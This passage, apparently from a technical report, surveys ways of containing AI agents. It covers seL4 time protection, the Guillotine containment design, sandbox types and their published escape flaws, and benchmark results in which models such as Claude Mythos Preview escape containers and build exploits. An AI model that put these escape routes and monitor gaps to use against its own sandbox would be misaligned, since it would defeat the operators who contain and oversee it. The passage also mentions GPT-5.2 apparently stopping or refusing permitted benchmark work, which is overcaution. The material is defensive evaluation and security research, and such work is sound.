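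A cache keeps recently used data close to the processor, where it's faster to reach. If two programs take turns on one processor, the first may displace some of the second's data from the cache, making that data slower to reach. The second program can use this delay to get some information about which memory the first one used, without reading any of it. The same applies to branch predictors, which guess what a program will do next, and to other parts that speed up future work by recording past work.

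Instruction-set manuals leave these details out so that manufacturers can redesign their processors without breaking existing software. seL4's proof therefore excludes timing channels. Its approach "has no concept of time", as Heiser, Klein and Murray write in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019). The gap directly affects only confidentiality. An agent can't overwrite a file through a timing channel, but it might learn a password that lets it do so.

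Spectre showed that harmless code can leak secrets too, because a processor that mispredicts what to run next may briefly run parts of a trustworthy program in a combination its programmer never intended. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* that an operating system can't rely on keeping leaky programs out and must prevent leaks whatever the programs do.

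Meltdown let programs read the kernel's data through traces left in the processor's cache. Some processors began to use data that a program had no permission to read, and blocked the access only after the data had affected the cache. The program's registers and memory still ended up as the processor's manual required. A proof based on the manual could therefore be correct even though the machine disclosed the kernel's data.

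### Time protection

Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, proposed that operating systems should control what programs can learn from timing, just as they already control access to memory. They implemented the idea in an experimental version of seL4. It separates domains, the groups of programs that must not leak to each other, in the following way:

1. The kernel divides the large caches outside the processor core. It gives each domain only memory that maps to that domain's part of the cache, so domains can't displace each other's data.
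2. When the processor switches domains, the kernel resets the caches, branch predictors and other hidden state inside the core, which it can't divide.
3. The kernel then waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next domain.

The wait is necessary because the time a reset takes can leak information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clearing a cache takes 20 microseconds if the last program changed nothing and 50 if it changed a lot. The next program could measure the difference and so receive a signal from the last one. Waiting until every switch has taken 50 microseconds removes the difference.

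Each domain also needs its own copy of the kernel, since a shared copy would leave traces in a shared part of the cache. Hyperthreading, which runs two threads on one core at once, has to be off unless both threads belong to the same domain.

Ge and colleagues found hidden state on ordinary x86 and Arm processors that software could not reset. Complete time protection "is not possible on present hardware", according to Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Time Protection*. The researchers therefore designed fence.t, a RISC-V instruction that clears the vulnerable state and makes the time a switch takes independent of what ran before. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues added it to a simple processor core in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022). Buckley and colleagues report that it closed all the known timing channels on that core, increased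 the silicon needed by 0.4%, and took no longer than clearing the main data cache.

Faster processors, which reorder instructions and keep much more hidden state, are harder to protect. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) describes a software-supported version of fence.t for one open-source core of this type and reports a 1.0% slowdown. A RISC-V task group is considering adding fence.t to the instruction set. This work does not change the x86 and Arm machines that most cloud customers use.

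Proving that time protection works is difficult because nobody outside the manufacturer knows the exact order in which a modern processor accesses memory. Buckley and colleagues avoid having to know it. For each domain d, they calculate TA(d), a set containing every address that the domain might touch, and prove that it stays within the part P(d) assigned to that domain:

TA(d) ⊆ P(d)

The set can safely include addresses the kernel does not touch. If the kernel reads one entry of a table, for example, the proof can count the whole table as touched. Any sequence of accesses within P(d) leaves other domains' parts of the cache unchanged, so the proof covers every possible order. The result guarantees time protection provided that the kernel tracks these addresses correctly and the hardware meets a stated contract, which includes a reliable reset.

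Connecting this result to seL4's code has taken years, including a period when the project had no funding. The C code touches addresses that don't appear in the abstract specification, so the usual refinement argument doesn't carry over directly. The original approach also broke seL4's existing proofs in more than 685 places, even after the team had repaired others, according to Sison's slides for a September 2026 talk. Sison (2026) reports in *Where are we with time protection?* that a new approach has eliminated the main cause of the breakages, but the verification is still unfinished.

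The proof in progress covers domains that are completely isolated from each other, but a useful agent has to hand over its work. Even one-way communication can leak information back to the sender if the receiver's use of shared memory affects the sender's timing. Copying data between separate areas prevents this but adds about 19–34% overhead per page of memory. The proof is also limited to one processor core and leaves out channels through shared memory controllers and physical effects such as heat and power use.

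### Guillotine

Time protection lets domains take turns on the same core. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes keeping a dangerous AI model off the hypervisor's cores. The model would run on its own cores, with its own caches and memory, and those cores would have no physical path to the hypervisor's memory. This would remove many side channels between the two because there would be no shared hardware to measure.

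The model could reach disks, networks and graphics processors only by leaving a request in a small shared area of memory. The hypervisor would examine the request, carry it out if acceptable and return the result. Each permitted connection would be a capability. The hypervisor could also pause the model, inspect its memory, clear its cores' hidden state or switch the cores off. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be small and formally verified, and cite seL4 and CertiKOS as precedents.

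The design also includes safeguards in case the proof's assumptions fail. The system could physically disconnect its cables or, as a last resort, destroy the machines. At least five of seven administrators would have to agree to relax the restrictions, while three could tighten them. If the administrators' control machine and the hypervisor lost contact, the system would disconnect itself.

Nobody has built the Guillotine design or measured its overhead. The model could still attack the shared memory area or encode information in permitted requests or their timing. The trusted computing base includes the special processors, the physical safeguards and a misbehaviour detector whose workings the paper does not specify. A verified hypervisor would reliably carry out the detector's decisions even when they were wrong.

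The design is also meant for the model itself, not the tools an agent runs. It prevents the model's cores from creating new executable code, to guard against self-improvement. A coding agent has to compile and run new programs, so it would need a second sandbox for that work.

### What searches of verified software have found

In April 2026 an AI agent searched lean-zip, a data-compression program that ten other agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. One of its main theorems covers any data x smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level k:

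decompress(compress(x, k)) = x

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the experiment. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent, a version of Claude, wouldn't know that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used several other analysis tools, and wrote 48 test files based on flaws previously found in similar software.

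After 105.8 million executions, the agent had found no memory fault in the verified code, but it had found two faults elsewhere. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unproved C++ code that supports every Lean program, and it affected every version of Lean released by then. The other was a denial-of-service fault in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. That parser was written in Lean, but nobody had proved anything about it, and it used a value from the file without checking it.

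The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but the theorems may not be the only reason for it. The agent attributed the code's memory safety to Lean's type system, which also applies to code without theorems. It found no memory fault in the unproved archive parser's own code either. Testing an unproved Lean version of the same program would help separate the effect of the theorems from that of the type system. The tools also checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they would have been less likely to detect a wrong answer. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, whereas an attacker can supply any file.

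An earlier search, by Yang and colleagues (2011), did look for wrong answers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. It found more than 325 faults in 11 compilers. As Fonseca and colleagues note, 11 of those faults were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. Six came from the unproved code that first interprets the C program. Another problem arose because CompCert's model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, so the compiler could produce an invalid instruction. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, caught the invalid instruction.

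Csmith found faults in the middle stages of every other compiler tested, where a program is rearranged to make it faster, but none in CompCert's verified versions of these stages. By early 2011 Yang and colleagues had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and could no longer make its development version produce wrong code. The random tests had helped show where more proof was needed, and CompCert's main developer had meanwhile extended the proof to some of the code where Csmith had found faults.

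Fonseca and colleagues relied more on people to read code, write tests and simulate network and disk failures. Over more than eight months, they found 16 faults in the three distributed systems. Two were in specifications, three were in tools, and 11 were in the "shim layer", which connects verified code to the network, disk and operating system. Nine of these 11 could crash or hang a server. One let a client insert extra commands into a request, a serious fault in anything meant to restrict what a client can do.

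Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in how the three systems implemented their protocols, the rules that keep the servers' copies consistent. Such protocols are notoriously hard to program, and four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported protocol faults in one year. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. One shim-layer fault also complicates the finding of no protocol mistakes, because a function generated from verified code could run out of memory, which the proof had assumed was unlimited, and crash the server.

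People have also tested a system built on seL4. Heiser reports that DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference to take over a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. The contest was short and took place five years before the current AI models, so it gives little indication of how long a determined search would take today.

### Whether attackers simply go round a proof

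These results support the pessimistic view that a proof just leads attackers to target whatever it doesn't cover. Searchers found faults in parsers, runtimes, network code and models of hardware, and an attacker may need only one. Untrusted input also tends to arrive through unproved code. Fonseca and colleagues note that each of the three systems they studied had its own custom shim layer, so mistakes fixed in one could remain in another.

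A more hopeful reading of the same results is that the proof leaves an area small enough to audit. A mistake in verified code can violate the proved property only if the specification or the tools contain a matching mistake that hides it. In the distributed systems, the faulty connecting parts usually amounted to a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that detected 13 of the 16 faults.

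seL4 on Arm has about 1,540 lines of unproved assembly and boot code. At ten tokens per line, an agent could read all of it in about 15,000 tokens, compared with 14 million for QEMU. About 1.2 million pairs of lines might interact, compared with about a trillion in QEMU. The smaller size helps an attacker as much as a defender, but a defender who searches first can repair what they find or extend the proof to cover it, as CompCert's developer did.

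The hopeful reading is therefore convincing for the kernel's own software, but less so for a complete machine. Fonseca and colleagues deliberately excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware from their search, so their finding that the faults lay in small connecting parts reflects where they looked. An agent's sandbox also needs drivers and some way to transfer files, which can easily be larger than seL4. Most commercial processors are harder still to check, because their designs are secret and far more complicated than a microkernel. The operator can't read those designs line by line, but any program running on the processor can measure its timing.

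## The sandboxes AI agents run in and their published escapes

Few developers run AI agents on a verified kernel. Most rely on the ordinary kernels of Linux, macOS and Windows or on general-purpose hypervisors, which rarely come with a proof of isolation. Anthropic uses three kinds of sandbox: gVisor for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service, a process sandbox on the developer's own machine for the coding agent Claude Code, and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork.

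### Process sandboxes

In a process sandbox, the host's kernel refuses certain requests from a program and anything it starts. On macOS, both Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex use Seatbelt, which comes with the operating system. On Linux, both use Bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program a restricted view of the file system. Codex also uses seccomp, a Linux feature that filters system calls, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. By default, commands that Codex runs on a developer's machine have no network access and can write only to the active workspace.

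Speed is a large part of the appeal of Bubblewrap and similar tools. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives their start-up time as about 30 milliseconds, compared with 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 a minute, starting a new Docker container for each command would take nine seconds of every minute, while starting Bubblewrap each time would take less than one.

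The boundary holds only if the entire host kernel, the tool that sets up the restrictions, and the policy it applies are all correct. Wang and Zheng, whose sandbox starts in about 6 milliseconds, state that they trust the host kernel and exclude kernel flaws and side channels from the attacks they consider.

A sandbox's protection depends on its settings as much as its code. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, so the agent's file tools and its connectors to other software run outside it. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop instead. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and in the most permissive mode it can do so without prompting the user. Users can disable these reruns. Anthropic warns that the sandbox is "not a complete isolation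 boundary". For fully unattended work, its *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends putting the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper that confines every part of it.

### Containers and gVisor

A container also needs a correct host kernel, plus a correct runtime, the program that sets up and starts the container. OpenAI runs the hosted version of Codex in containers. A setup phase can use the network to install software, and then the agent runs, offline by default. Before the agent starts, OpenAI removes any secrets that setup needed, so the agent can't leak them, just as it couldn't use a network card that had been left out.

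gVisor's substitute kernel, the Sentry, passes no system call straight through to the host. It cannot create network sockets there unless the operator turns on host networking. A separate helper process manages the container's files, though a setting called directfs lets the Sentry open files on the host itself. A contained program that took over the Sentry would still have to find a second flaw to reach the rest of the host, using the limited host calls available to it.

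gVisor's developers wrote the Sentry in Go, a memory-safe language, and keep the code that bypasses Go's protections in specially named files so that reviewers can find it. They also fuzz the Sentry continuously. These are good engineering rules, but they are not a proof, and gVisor relies on the host for defence against side channels. Its developers also warn against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a sandbox safer by itself, since the software that simulates devices for a virtual machine can be more complicated than an ordinary system call.

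### Virtual machines and the parts of Firecracker with proofs

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine built on Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor. The virtual machine can access only the host folders that the user has chosen, and the user's credentials stay outside it. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms, two of which would still work if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine's kernel. The agent program originally ran inside the virtual machine too, but the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the program to the host and left the code it executes inside. Connectors that users install locally now run on the host as well.

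Both companies recommend virtual machines for stronger separation. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to run agent workloads in isolated environments, such as virtual machines, and to separate users who must not share data.

Many hosted sandboxes use Firecracker, which Amazon built to run many small virtual machines. Each Firecracker process runs one virtual machine with a few simulated devices (Kani, 2022). Firecracker's designers, quoted in The Morning Paper's *Firecracker* (2020), say the main benefit is moving the critical interface from the operating system to a boundary with hardware support and simpler software. Isolation still depends on the processor, Firecracker's device code and KVM, the hypervisor in the host's Linux kernel. The SeKVM proofs cover a modified research version of KVM, not the one that Firecracker users normally run.

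Amazon's engineers have proved properties of some of Firecracker's own code using Kani, a tool that turns Rust code and a required property into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any input violates the property. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the rate limiter, which stops one virtual machine from taking more than its share of disk or network traffic. The example is a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, x and y. It starts with a = x and b = y, then replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a mod b) until b reaches zero.

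For 64-bit numbers the loop runs at most 93 times. Kani can copy the loop's body 94 times and reason about all 2^128 pairs of inputs at once, but in this case the solver had not finished after an hour. Delmas and colleagues instead supplied an invariant, which says that every step keeps the same common divisors:

d divides a and b ⇔ d divides b and (a mod b)

Kani then only had to check that a single step preserves this fact, which took 0.54 seconds. The solver could not use the fact to prove the natural conclusion, that the answer divides both x and y, so the finished proof shows only that the answer is greater than zero.

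AWS's *How Open Source Projects are Using Kani to Write Better Software* reports that this work found five bugs in the rate limiter, the most significant of which let a virtual machine exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. Another bug, in the VirtIO code that carries data between guest and host, let a guest crash Firecracker during startup. Kani's proofs now run on every change to Firecracker's code. Each proof covers one prepared case and depends on the inputs and conditions an engineer specified for it. The proofs guarantee properties of particular functions, but together they don't prove that a guest can't escape.

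### Network allowlists

An allowlist limits an agent's connections to approved destinations, usually by sending all traffic through a proxy. The proxy and the process that turns names into addresses must both be correct. The approved servers must also reject any harmful request from the agent, which is the hardest condition to meet because the operator seldom controls them.

Claude Code's proxy filters connections by the destination name that the connecting program supplies, and by default it does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that sandboxed code may be able to disguise a connection to an unapproved host. OpenAI says its check against misleading name lookups reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an internal policy that requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

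After the leak through Claude Cowork's permitted route, Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants access to every function the domain offers. It fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token, so an attacker's key no longer works. Because the proxy checks whose authority a request uses as well as where it is going, it is closer than the old rule to the capability systems that Hardy recommended.

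Vercel Sandbox, a commercial service for running agents' code, had a related weakness. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company AIR found a way to make an approved server pass data to an unapproved one during the handling of digital certificates. The sandbox never contacted the second server, so a proof that it connected only to approved addresses would have been true despite the flaw. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, though it appeared to be longstanding. When AIR announced it in October 2026, Vercel had no fix and, according to AIR, did not yet know how to make one.

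In Anthropic's experience, the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp held, but the company's own additions failed. Anthropic names the allowlist proxy and three reported vulnerabilities in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the project. Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in verified systems, where most of the faults were in custom code around the core.

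### runc and the misdirected name

runc is the runtime that starts containers for Docker and many other systems. While it sets up a container it has power over the host, and it has to work with files that the container's creator supplied. CVE-2024-21626, disclosed in January 2024, arose because runc left open a reference to the host's files that a container could inherit.

More flaws followed in November 2025, with severity scores of 7.3 out of 10. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes how an attacker could use symbolic links (files that redirect to another location) or related timing tricks to make runc expose sensitive parts of the host. One of the flaws is mainly a more sophisticated version of a flaw from 2019, according to OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025). The earlier repair had closed one route but left the general mistake in place for about six years.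 Another symbolic-link flaw, which appeared in June 2026, allowed only limited changes to the host's files and did not work under Docker, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026).

These faults resemble the one in Hardy's compiler because a program with authority over the host looks up a name, and someone without that authority has chosen where it leads. Firecracker's "jailer", a companion program meant to contain an attacker who has already escaped the virtual machine, also had a symbolic-link flaw that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Amazon disclosed it in January 2026 in AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026). Anthropic warns developers of agent sandboxes to resolve links before checking a path.

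A coding agent that builds and starts containers may have a great deal of influence over how runc sets them up, while an agent that only runs commands inside a container that is already set up has little.

### Copy Fail and the Linux kernel

Three of the best-known Linux kernel flaws let an ordinary program change data it was only supposed to read. Dirty Cow, a race condition, entered the kernel in 2007, and developers fixed it in October 2016. Dirty Pipe entered in 2020 and lasted until February 2022. Copy Fail became public on 29 April 2026 after almost a decade in the kernel.

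Copy Fail is a logic flaw in the part of the kernel that provides encryption services to programs. Developers introduced it in 2017 with an optimisation meant to avoid copying data. According to SecurityBuzz's *How Copy Fail Turned Linux's Memory Efficiency Against Itself*, it arose from the combination of three unrelated changes, so a reviewer looking at any one of them could easily have missed it. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found it with help from the company's AI code-analysis tool, as Infosecurity Magazine reports.

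The kernel's developers repaired it quickly, but the repair took much longer to reach users. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* and the other public records give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Lee reports the flaw to the kernel's security team |
| 1 April | Developers commit the repair to the main kernel |
| 22 April | The flaw receives a CVE number |
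| 29 April | Theori discloses it, and a working exploit is public within a day |
| 1 May | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds it to its catalogue of exploited flaws |
| 15 May | CISA's deadline for US federal agencies to act |

Most Linux distributions had no patched kernel ready when the vulnerability was disclosed, according to Docker (2026). On 27 May Docker still listed Ubuntu as waiting for one, but Infosecurity Magazine lists Ubuntu among the distributions that provide the fix. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)*, which reproduces CISA's entry, records successful exploitation but no confirmed use in ransomware.

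Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory that all containers on a host share, and Copy Fail let a program alter those copies. A change made in one container could therefore affect the host and any other container using the same file. An attacker needed nothing beyond what a container with Docker's default settings allows.

Docker tried to protect users by blocking the vulnerable part of the kernel, which took two releases even though its engineers knew exactly what they wanted to block. The first attempt filtered system calls, but Linux has an older call that does the same job, and the filter can't inspect its details. Docker blocked that call entirely, which cut off networking for many 32-bit programs. The second attempt used security modules inside the kernel, which check the operation itself, whichever call requested it. Hosts without those modules remained only partly protected.

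Virtual machines offered better protection. E2B, a company that sells sandboxes for agents, runs each one in its own Firecracker virtual machine, and its *Not affected by Copy Fail* argues that an attacker would also have needed a Firecracker escape. E2B has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument follows from the design. Copy Fail could give an agent control of the guest's kernel and copies of files, but the host's copies were in separate memory. The day after the flaw was disclosed, Daytona, which also sells agent sandboxes, published a security update about how it affected Daytona's own infrastructure.

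### gVisor and the hypervisors

gVisor's record is short. NVD's *CVE-2025-2713 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a fault in file permissions that let unprivileged users read restricted files. Another entry, from May 2024, concerns a counting mistake that could let an attacker with full privileges inside the sandbox shut the sandbox down, according to AKAOMA's *CVE-2023-7258 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2024). Neither describes contained code taking over the host. releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor* lists only a few flaws in total.

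In April 2026, Amazon disclosed a more serious fault in Firecracker and published fixed versions at the same time. Firecracker's newer code for connecting simulated devices could write outside the memory it should have used. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an attacker with full control of the guest could crash Firecracker or potentially run code on the host. Running code required further conditions, such as an unusual guest kernel, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026). The fault first appeared in version 1.13.0, released in 2025, less than a year before the disclosure. Firecracker is written in Rust, but Rust's protections did not prevent this fault or the one that Carlini and colleagues reported.

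VENOM (CVE-2015-3456), the best-known old flaw in this group, is a buffer overflow in QEMU, the much larger program that simulates devices for KVM and other hypervisors. The security company CrowdStrike disclosed it in May 2015, but it had been in QEMU's simulated floppy disk controller since 2004. On some systems the controller stayed active even after an administrator had disabled the floppy drive, so removing a device protects the host only if its code is removed too.

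Escapes through KVM itself are rarer. Google's Project Zero published one in 2021 (CVE-2021-29657) that needed no flaw in QEMU. It exploited a race condition in KVM's support for running one virtual machine inside another on AMD processors. Researchers found the bug about five months after it became exploitable, and KVM's developers fixed it in March 2021.

On 4 March 2025 Broadcom, VMware's owner, fixed three VMware flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The most severe, CVE-2025-22224, was a race condition that led to a write outside permitted memory. It let an administrator of a guest virtual machine run code in the host process serving that machine. CISA added all three flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities the same day. A year earlier, VMware had fixed CVE-2024-22252, a flaw that made its simulated USB controller use memory after releasing it.

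### Browser sandboxes

Many agents use browsers, whose sandboxes are perhaps the most heavily attacked of all. A browser runs each website's code in a process with few rights, which can reach files and other services only through a more powerful process. In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky caught attackers using CVE-2025-2783, a logic error in how Chrome and Windows exchanged references to resources. Google released a fix on 25 March. Firefox's developers then searched their own code for the same pattern, found a similar flaw and fixed it two days later. The Chrome disclosure had shown them where to look, but such disclosures help defenders only if they find the related flaw before attackers do.

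### What a count of CVEs can show

The number of published flaws depends on how many exist and on how hard people have looked:

flaws found = flaws present × share found

A hypothetical sandbox with 200 flaws, of which searchers have found 5%, has ten published entries. A sandbox with only ten flaws, all of them found, also has ten entries but is far safer today. Software attracts more searchers when it is popular or becomes a security boundary.

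Counting rules also change. In February 2024 the Linux kernel's developers began assigning CVE numbers themselves, giving one to almost any fix that might matter for security. The kernel's yearly total rose from hundreds to thousands, although its code had not suddenly become worse. A short list can also mislead. If ten equally skilled searchers have independently failed to find an escape, each could still have had up to a 26% chance of finding one, since at that rate all ten would fail one time in twenty. After a thousand failures, that upper limit falls to 0.3%. Nobody publishes the number of failed searches for gVisor or any other sandbox, because people seldom write about searches that find nothing.

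Individual entries can be uninformative too. NVD's *CVE-2026-31431 Detail*, the official entry for Copy Fail, repeats the developers' description of the repair as removing an optimisation that added complexity and brought no benefit. It doesn't mention that the flaw could give any user control of the machine. The entry went up a week before disclosure, when someone skimming the catalogue could have taken it for routine tidying.

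Lists of published escapes omit much of what lets an agent out. For example, a developer may leave Claude Code's sandbox off or approve too broad a domain, and the product's documentation allows both choices. *AI Code Sandboxes*, a comparative security study of these products from June 2026, cites a survey that lists measuring sandbox fidelity as an open challenge. The programmer Simon Willison, in a note on Anthropic's account of its products, complained that makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for users to know how far to trust them.

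The dates are more useful than the number of published escapes. VENOM existed for 11 years, and Dirty Cow and Copy Fail for about nine each, in code that many skilled people had reason to examine, so years without a known escape are weak evidence that none exists. The dates don't establish how long a typical flaw survives, because some flaws haven't been found yet. Copy Fail also allows a comparison between boundaries. It crossed between containers because they share a kernel, but it had no such route between virtual machines with separate kernels. This supports the usual preference for virtual machines better than any comparison of escape counts.

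### Comparing verified kernels fairly

seL4's verified code has had no known functional correctness defect in more than 15 years of testing and use. Taken alone, that record would suffer from the same weakness as gVisor's, because far fewer people have attacked seL4 than Linux. It is also a record from aircraft, vehicles and defence systems, and not from hosting AI agents with a shell. The theorem provides most of the evidence, and the clean record is what the theorem predicts.

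A fair comparison depends on knowing where each flaw lay. A fault in seL4's multicore version, in a driver or in an unproved processor configuration would not contradict the proofs, and neither would a timing leak. A violation of a proved property in verified code would mean that an assumption or a tool had failed. A catalogue that lists flaws by product does not make this distinction, so readers may trust an unproved configuration because another was proved, or dismiss the proofs because of a fault in unproved code.

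Amazon's published examples of proofs for Firecracker cover the rate limiter and part of the VirtIO code. The April 2026 flaw was in device code that became vulnerable years after those proofs began. This is consistent with proofs protecting the code they cover, but one flaw is not enough to establish that, especially since the proved functions are a small part of the program. The Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon announced only in December 2025, may eventually provide better evidence because it combines a proof with a large commercial cloud.

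| Boundary | Kind of guarantee | Published record |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt, Bubblewrap) | Search cost; depends on the host's kernel and on settings | Exposed to host kernel flaws that contained code can reach; gaps in coverage get no CVE |
| Container (runc and Linux) | Search cost | Repeated runc flaws involving redirected names; Copy Fail hidden for about nine years |
| gVisor | Search cost, with a narrow route to the host | Few entries; number of failed searches unknown |
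| Firecracker | Search cost for isolation; proofs for some functions | Potential code execution on the host disclosed in April 2026; jailer flaw in January 2026 |
| QEMU and KVM | Search cost | VENOM hidden for 11 years in QEMU; a KVM escape found after about five months |
| VMware | Search cost | Attackers used three flaws before the March 2025 fixes |
| Browser sandbox | Search cost | Attackers used a Chrome escape before the March 2025 fix |
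| Network allowlist | Search cost, and trust in every approved server | Leaks through permitted routes in Claude Cowork and Vercel Sandbox |
| seL4, verified configurations | Proof, on stated assumptions | No known functional correctness defect in verified code; little use for AI agents |
| seL4, unproved configurations | Search cost for whatever the proofs omit | Faults here do not count against the proofs |

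## How far AI agents have lowered the cost of finding a flaw

The strength of nearly every boundary that AI agents run behind depends on how much work it takes to find and exploit a flaw. Until recently, most of that work required scarce specialists. In 2026, several teams measured how much of it a model can do and what that costs.

### Escaping through known weaknesses

For containers, the most direct measurement is SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), released in March 2026. Of its 18 tasks, eight concern the container runtime and its settings, six the host's kernel, and four the software that manages large groups of containers. Each attempt works like this:

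1. The researchers start a virtual machine, put a file containing a secret string in it, and run a container inside it. They deliberately leave one documented weakness in the set-up.
2. The agent gets a command line inside the container, usually with administrator's rights there. It knows that it has to get out, but not which weakness is present.
3. The attempt succeeds only if the agent submits the secret string. An agent that escapes from the container is still inside the virtual machine.

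In AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced professional would need. Large models usually solved tasks at levels 1 and 2, which would take a professional less than half an hour. These include escaping containers with far too many privileges. At level 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model solved a task at level 4 or 5. The paper estimates that the hardest tasks would take an experienced specialist one to two hours.

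Averaged over many different weaknesses, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Marchand and colleagues warn that a failure at 100,000 tokens does not rule out success with a larger budget.

Some of the failures may have been refusals. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, it stopped using its tools before its budget ran out, and nearly half of its attempts contained wording that resembled a refusal. The 27% figure may therefore understate what GPT-5.2 could do if it kept trying.

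According to AISI, every successful escape used a weakness that was already public. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent recognises and exploits a known weakness, which is only part of the work of finding a new one. To separate the two skills, the researchers also ran attempts in which they told the agent which weakness was present. The hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks. It helped GPT-5 succeed faster on small budgets but did not improve its results on large ones.

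Newer models overtook these results within two months. Marchand and colleagues tested several of them with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox crashed and stopped responding, usually early on, while the agent was trying a destructive exploit. The researchers count a crash as a failure because a real operator would notice it, but an attacker with a private copy of the sandbox could crash it as often as necessary.

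Mythos's perfect score means that an operator who leaves a documented weakness in place should expect a capable agent to find it. It doesn't mean that Mythos can escape from any container, since every task had a weakness to find and nobody was monitoring the agent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose advice the researchers cite, recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it. In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits tested GPT-5.6-Cyber against an ordinary virtual machine. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which the tester concludes, from how often the model succeeded, that such a machine can't contain a capable agent.

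### Finding new flaws and building exploits

Carlini and colleagues tested how well Mythos could turn known flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but it built a working exploit from them only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos, the model built 181 working exploits and gained control of the processor's registers in 29 more cases. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed all of these vulnerabilities.

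An exploit of this kind usually gives an attacker control of a single website's process, which is still inside the browser's sandbox. In another case, Mythos chained four vulnerabilities in a browser to escape both its sandbox and the operating system's.

A second test gave the models no vulnerability to start from. Each model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and the team graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached grade 1 in 150 to 175 cases and grade 2 in about 100, but grade 3 only once. Mythos produced 595 crashes at grades 1 and 2, and reached grade 5 in ten fully patched projects.

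These abilities also reduce the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos to find a way to run code on another machine, left it working overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning.

Anthropic's search has already found faults in real sandboxes. Anthropic's (2026) public list of its models' findings includes the Firecracker fault that Amazon disclosed in April, the runc fault that appeared in June, and two Linux kernel flaws that could give an ordinary user greater privileges.

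### What the models found in Firefox

Firefox is one of the few large programs with good figures from before and after AI agents began searching it for flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it repaired in all of 2025. Mythos then found 271 more, which Mozilla repaired in Firefox 150 in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of these as high, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Including fixes for bugs found in other ways, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

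Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, but they only read the code and raised too many false alarms. The newer system gives each agent a file, tells the agent that the file contains a bug, and asks for a test that triggers the bug. The agent can run its tests, so it can discard guesses that don't work. Other parts of the system remove duplicates and track each bug until Mozilla releases a fix.

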